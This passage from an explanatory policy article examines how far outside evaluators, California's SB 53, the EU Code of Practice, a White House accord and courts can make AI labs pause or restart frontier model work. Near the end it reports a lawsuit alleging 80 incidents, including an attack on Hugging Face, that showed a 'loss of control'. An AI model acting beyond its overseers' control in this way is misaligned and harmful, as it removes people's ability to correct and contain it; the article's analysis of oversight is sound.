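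Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If OpenAI staff who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

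The main gap for a pause is that none of the four evaluators will assess whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The published terms also give none of them a vote on restarting. When OpenAI reported its restart, METR and Redwood had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found. A stronger arrangement would let evaluators test such fixes before work resumed and publish their opinion on whether the lab had met its condition for restarting. The lab could still overrule them, but it would have to do so publicly.

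### What the law requires

Companies have signed up to several outside rules, but these do little to force a halt:

| Rule | What it requires on halting | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) | Only what a company's own published framework promises | The state's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
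| White House accord of September 2026 | No publicly reported duty to halt | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. This gives it a reason to promise less. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

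Companies can also keep their strongest promises out of the document they publish to comply with the law. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. Under the framework's safeguard rules, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the rules don't commit it to stop developing the model. That promise is in the separate Preparedness Framework, so California might be unable to fine OpenAI for breaking it. Anthropic also has a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the Mythos dispute could be irrelevant under SB 53.

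The EU Code of Practice comes closest to a legal rule for pausing. Developers who sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. But the developer sets the standard for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement about whether a model meets it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to companies that do not sign. The Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This power is better suited to stopping a release than a training run elsewhere.

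The White House accord focuses on oversight. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Reuters reported in December that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could specify who must approve a restart. If they don't, an auditor could report that a company had ignored its own condition for restarting work, but could not make it stop.

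Courts may become another check. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Courts can punish a company for restarting too early, and a lawsuit might lead to binding conditions on its future work. But lawsuits usually begin after the harm has happened, and a judge may need years to decide a question that a lab has to settle in days.
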